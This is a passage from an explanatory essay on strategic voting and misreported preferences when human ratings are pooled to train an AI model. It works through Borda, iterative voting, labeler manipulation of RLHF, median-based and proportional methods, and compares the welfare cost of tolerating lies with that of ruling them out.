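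Lying can still make the outcome of a particular vote worse. In the earlier Borda example, the 40 raters who like *bold* best can beat the 60 who like *caution* best by ranking *caution* below *refuse*, everyone's last choice. Suppose every rater values her favorite at 1, her second choice at 0.7 and *refuse* at 0. *Caution* is then worth 88 in total and *bold* 82. The forty gain 12 by lying, but the sixty lose 18. If the forty valued *caution* at only 0.4, it would be worth 76 in total, and the same lie would do more good than harm.

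The sixty could undo the damage by burying *bold*, but only if they knew what was happening. The fairness objection to tolerating strategy is that it gives extra influence to people who understand the rule and can guess how others will report. Eggers and Vivyan found that older and richer British voters were more strategic, so the advantage may go to people who already have more influence. A higher total doesn't answer this objection, because the people who lose may be the ones who didn't know how to report strategically.

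Dowding and van Hees defend some manipulation on ethical grounds. As Lehtinen explains, they distinguish voting for an option to help it win, which they call sincere manipulation, from voting for it to help a different option win, which they find more suspect. A supporter of *refuse* who votes for *caution* is manipulating sincerely, because they want *caution* to win. The forty who praise *refuse* without wanting any refusals are engaged in the more suspect kind.

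By this standard, a user who rates a bold answer "terrible" to get a bit more caution is closer to the sincere kind, because even though she exaggerates, she pushes in the direction she wants. A rater who praises hedging about cooking because she wants hedging about medicine is closer to the other kind. In Lehtinen's simulations, moving a second choice to the top always helped when it was the only strategy available. Burying helped only if some options were much better liked as second choices than others.

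### Voting again after seeing the totals

Some procedures, such as online scheduling polls, let people change their votes after seeing how others have voted. *Strategic Behavior is Bliss* (Kavner and Xia, 2021) studies a version in which everyone starts with an honest vote and the option with the most votes wins. People then change their votes one at a time, whenever doing so immediately improves the result for them, until nobody can gain.

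Repeated voting works like a tie-breaker, because only options that start within about one vote of the lead can win. If two options are nearly tied, supporters of the others choose between them, and the one that more people prefer wins. When all rankings are equally likely, this raises total welfare on average. The expected total gain stays roughly constant as the electorate grows, because near-ties become rarer but each one affects more people, so with a million users the gain per person is negligible.

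The worst case is much less comforting. Suppose 32 people choose among versions A, B and C of an assistant, with ties going to A. Each values her first choice at 1, her second at 0.5 and her third at 0.

| People | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 11 | A | C | B |
| 11 | B | A | C |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 6 | C | B | A |

A wins the honest vote on the tie-break. Then C's supporters start switching, some to B and some to A, and B eventually wins by 16 to 15. Total value falls from 18.5 to 14. Kavner and Xia proved that such a loss can grow in proportion to the number of voters, so the loss per person need not shrink in a larger electorate. With a million people and the same pattern of preferences, it would be about 0.14 points each.

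The order in which people change their votes can also decide the winner. Kavner and Xia mention that a virtual assistant could tell users when to change theirs. Whoever controls the assistant would then have some power over the result.

They also describe earlier worst-case results by Brânzei and colleagues, who measured welfare by the points that the voting rule awards. When the option with the most votes wins, the option elected after repeated voting has at most one fewer honest first-choice vote than the honest winner, the option that would win if everyone voted honestly. Under Borda with at least four options, the honest winner's score can exceed the final winner's by a factor that grows with the number of voters. Borda therefore does badly in this worst case, although it does well in Lehtinen's average results.

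Even the average gain isn't guaranteed when some rankings are more common than others. In *Average-Case Analysis of Iterative Voting*, Kavner and Xia (2024) extended their analysis to more kinds of electorates and found that repeated voting improves welfare in some and reduces it in others.

### How many people gain

Another way to judge strategic voting is to count the people who prefer its result to the honest one. In *The Welfare Economics of Tactical Voting in Democracies*, Demeze, Moyouwou and Pongou (2016) did this for results that no group of voters could change to the benefit of all its members. They found that when a large electorate chooses among three options and the one with the most votes wins, between half and two thirds of voters gain in cases where strategy changes the winner.

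When strategic voting replaces the honest winner, at least half of voters gain, because if more than half preferred the honest winner, they could all vote for it and bring it back. At most two thirds gain, because the honest winner must have been the favorite of at least a third of voters, who lose when it is replaced. Demeze and colleagues found the same limits for Borda. Under the veto rule, anywhere from a third of voters to all of them can gain.

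Strategic reports can benefit a majority while lowering total welfare. Suppose three raters prefer A to B to C, two prefer B to C to A, and two prefer C to B to A. A wins an honest vote, but if C's supporters vote for B, B wins four to three. If the four raters who prefer B to A each gain 0.1 and the other three each lose 0.8, total welfare falls by 2.

### One labeler against thirty-nine

When an AI is trained on people's comparisons of answers, a small lie can do moderate damage. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that each labeler values some features of an answer more than others. The method they attack estimates each labeler's preferences separately, adds them up and chooses the behavior with the highest total, allowing for uncertainty in the estimates.

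One of their examples has two labelers. To put it in terms of an assistant, suppose the first cares only about clarity and the second only about warmth. One answer scores 0.5 on both, and another scores 0.75 on clarity and 0 on warmth. With honest labels, the first answer wins with a total of 1 against 0.75. If the first labeler pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes clarity, the second answer wins. She gains 0.25 and the other labeler loses 0.5.

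Kleine Buening and colleagues also construct a case in which one labeler ruins the result for everyone else. With 40 labelers, the numbers could be:

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---:|---:|
| True value to the 39 honest labelers together | 38.996 | 0 |
| True value to the strategic labeler | 0 | 0.01 |
| Value the strategic labeler reports | 0 | 38.998 |

Answer B has a lot of a feature that nobody cares about, such as a quirk of formatting. The strategic labeler pretends to love this feature in order to gain a hundredth of a point. As a result, B wins narrowly, and total welfare falls from about 39 to 0.01.

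The example works because each honest labeler's preference has a strength of 1, while the method accepts reports with a strength of up to 39, so one extreme report can match all 39 honest ones combined. Among a million users, a single person could do the same only if the method accepted a report 999,999 times as strong as anyone else's. A developer can prevent that by capping the strength. With a cap of 2, at least 14 of the 40 labelers would have to tell the same lie. Among a million users, just over a third would have to.

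Ordinary pooled training inherently limits a single rater's influence. Under the conditions Wojtowicz and colleagues describe, a rater who wavers between answers always gains by exaggerating more, but her influence can't exceed her share of the labels. Suppose a rater would honestly choose the cautious answer 73% of the time but instead chooses it every time. If she is one of 40 equally active raters, the assistant gives that answer about 0.7 percentage points more often. With a million raters, the increase is about 0.00003 points. The limit no longer holds if the developer optimizes so strongly for high scores that the assistant nearly always gives the same answer.

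### The price of ruling out lies

Strategyproofness can also greatly reduce welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues found that it might leave 40 labelers with only a fortieth of the best possible welfare. This could happen if each labeler has a different favorite answer, worth 1 to her and almost nothing to anyone else, and they all have the same second choice, worth almost 1 to each of them. Choosing the shared second choice gives a total of nearly 40, while a method that follows one labeler's favorite gives about 1, even if it picks the labeler at random.

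Most disagreements are less extreme. Suppose 28 of the 40 labelers want one answer, the other 12 want another, and each values her favorite at 1 and the other answer at 0. Choosing the majority's answer gives the best total, 28. Following a randomly chosen labeler gives 0.7 × 28 + 0.3 × 12 = 23.2 on average, or 83% of the best. If a million users split the same way, this lottery still achieves 83%, rather than a millionth. A majority vote between the two answers achieves 100% and is also strategyproof.

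Like the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, this worst-case result proves only that a bad case exists, and a large pool of ordinary users may never produce one. The result is more relevant when someone is looking for the bad case. An organized group, for example, might search for a feature that others ignore. Adding honest users doesn't necessarily stop such a group, especially if the method accepts extreme reports.

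A strategyproof lottery over labelers does worst when a small group with very strong feelings faces a large majority that barely cares. Wojtowicz and colleagues looked for this situation in data on kidney allocation, food donations, AI answers and trolley problems, and didn't find it in any of them. The lottery lost only a limited fraction of the best possible welfare in these datasets. However, the researchers estimated preferences from people's choices using features they selected, so the welfare figures leave out any preference those features didn't capture.

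Some of the 2,387 people in the data on AI answers were worse off than if the assistant had chosen at random. This was true under the lottery, standard training and even the policy with the highest total welfare. Guaranteeing everyone a minimum level of welfare removed the worst losses but lowered average welfare, mainly because accommodating a few people's preferences made others much worse off.

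### Taking the median of each preference

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a compromise between honesty and welfare. Their method works as follows:

1. Estimate from each labeler's comparisons how much she likes or dislikes each feature, with a margin of error.
2. Take the median across labelers for each feature separately.
3. Choose the behavior that does best when the medians take their least favorable values within the margins.

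A labeler who likes warmth gains nothing by claiming to adore it, for the same reason that exaggeration doesn't move the median on a scale. The method is only approximately strategyproof because estimation errors can give a labeler's estimated preference the wrong sign. If each labeler makes n comparisons and answers have d features, the most she can gain by lying is roughly proportional to √(d/n). This maximum is larger if her comparisons cover the possible behaviors poorly.

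The guarantee on welfare depends on the number of labelers, k. Leaving out constants and slowly growing factors, the loss compared with the best policy is at most about

√(d/k) + k√(d/n).

Adding labelers shrinks the first term but increases the second, unless each labeler also makes more comparisons. Going from 40 labelers to 1,000 multiplies k by 25, so each would have to make 625 times as many comparisons to keep the second term the same. A million users who each press thumbs-up once would get no useful guarantee. But the formula gives only an upper limit, so the method might do much better in practice.

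The guarantee also holds only if the assistant can vary each feature independently. Otherwise a labeler might gain by misstating a preference about one feature to influence another, as with cooking and medicine. The developer must also know the relevant features and who supplied each label, so the ratings can't be fully anonymous.

The welfare result also assumes that the median preference gets closer to the average as labelers are added, which is reasonable if opinion is roughly symmetrical but not if it is lopsided. Suppose 70% of labelers mildly favor warnings, with a strength of 1, and 30% strongly dislike them, with a strength of −5. The median is 1 and the average is −0.8, so however many labelers there are, the method would add warnings even though people dislike them on balance.

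### Limiting what a group can gain

A developer can also accept that groups will lie, and limit how much they gain by lying. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) designed a method that gives each answer a probability roughly in line with the share of people who like it best. Comparisons don't reveal that share directly, but if an answer wins only 40% of its comparisons with some rival, at most 40% of people can like it best. The method therefore makes each answer's probability proportional to its lowest win rate against any rival.

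In the example with 60 supporters of *caution* and 40 of *bold*, the worst results are 60% for *caution*, 40% for *bold* and 0% for *refuse*, so the assistant would be cautious 60% of the time and bold 40% of the time. If the 40 supporters of *bold* bury *caution*, these figures stay the same, so the lie doesn't change the assistant's behavior.

A group that makes up a share w of the pool can't raise its favorite's probability above (w + 1)/2 by lying. For a group of 10%, that limit is 55%, which isn't very reassuring, but the method usually allows much less. For example, if the favorite's lowest win rate against any rival is 20% when everyone reports honestly, the limit is about 18%.

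Kim and colleagues tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 movies. When one group lied, the probability that its favorite was chosen rose by 6.1 percentage points on average under a form of RLHF that always picks the top-scoring movie, and by 0.09 points under one version of their method. However, their method's recommendations were less popular. People preferred the RLHF choice to a random movie 78% of the time, compared with 60% for the most proportional version. An assistant that gives bold medical advice 40% of the time might also be unacceptable for reasons unrelated to voting.

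### Tolerating misreports or preventing them

The developer can now compare two losses. The expected loss from tolerating misreports is

chance that misreports change the result × average loss when they do.

The loss from strategic reporting is negative if strategic reports improve the result on average. The other loss is how much worse the result is under a strategyproof rule, even when everyone is honest.

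In the Borda example with second choices worth 0.7, successful burying lowers the total from 88 to 82, a loss of 6. A strategyproof lottery that follows a random rater's favorite picks *caution* 60% of the time and *bold* 40% of the time. Its average total is 85.6, a loss of 2.4. Borda is therefore the better choice unless the forty have more than a 40% chance of burying successfully.

For an average of ratings, the answer can depend on how the developer measures welfare. In the earlier example, 70% of users want a boldness of 0.6 and 30% want 0.2. Lower numbers are better in both of the right-hand columns:

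| Rule and behavior | Result | Average distance from ideals | Average squared distance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mean, everyone honest | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.034 |
| Mean, 39% exaggerate | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.041 |
| Mean, in equilibrium | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.048 |
| Median | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.048 |

If being twice as far from one's ideal is twice as bad, exaggeration improves the result, and the developer might as well use the median so that people can report honestly. Puppe and Rollmann's laboratory participants also did better under a form of median. If large distances are disproportionately bad, as they might be for users who get dangerous advice, squared distance is the better measure. The mean then does better than the median even when 39% of users exaggerate, and loses its advantage only when exaggeration reaches the equilibrium level.
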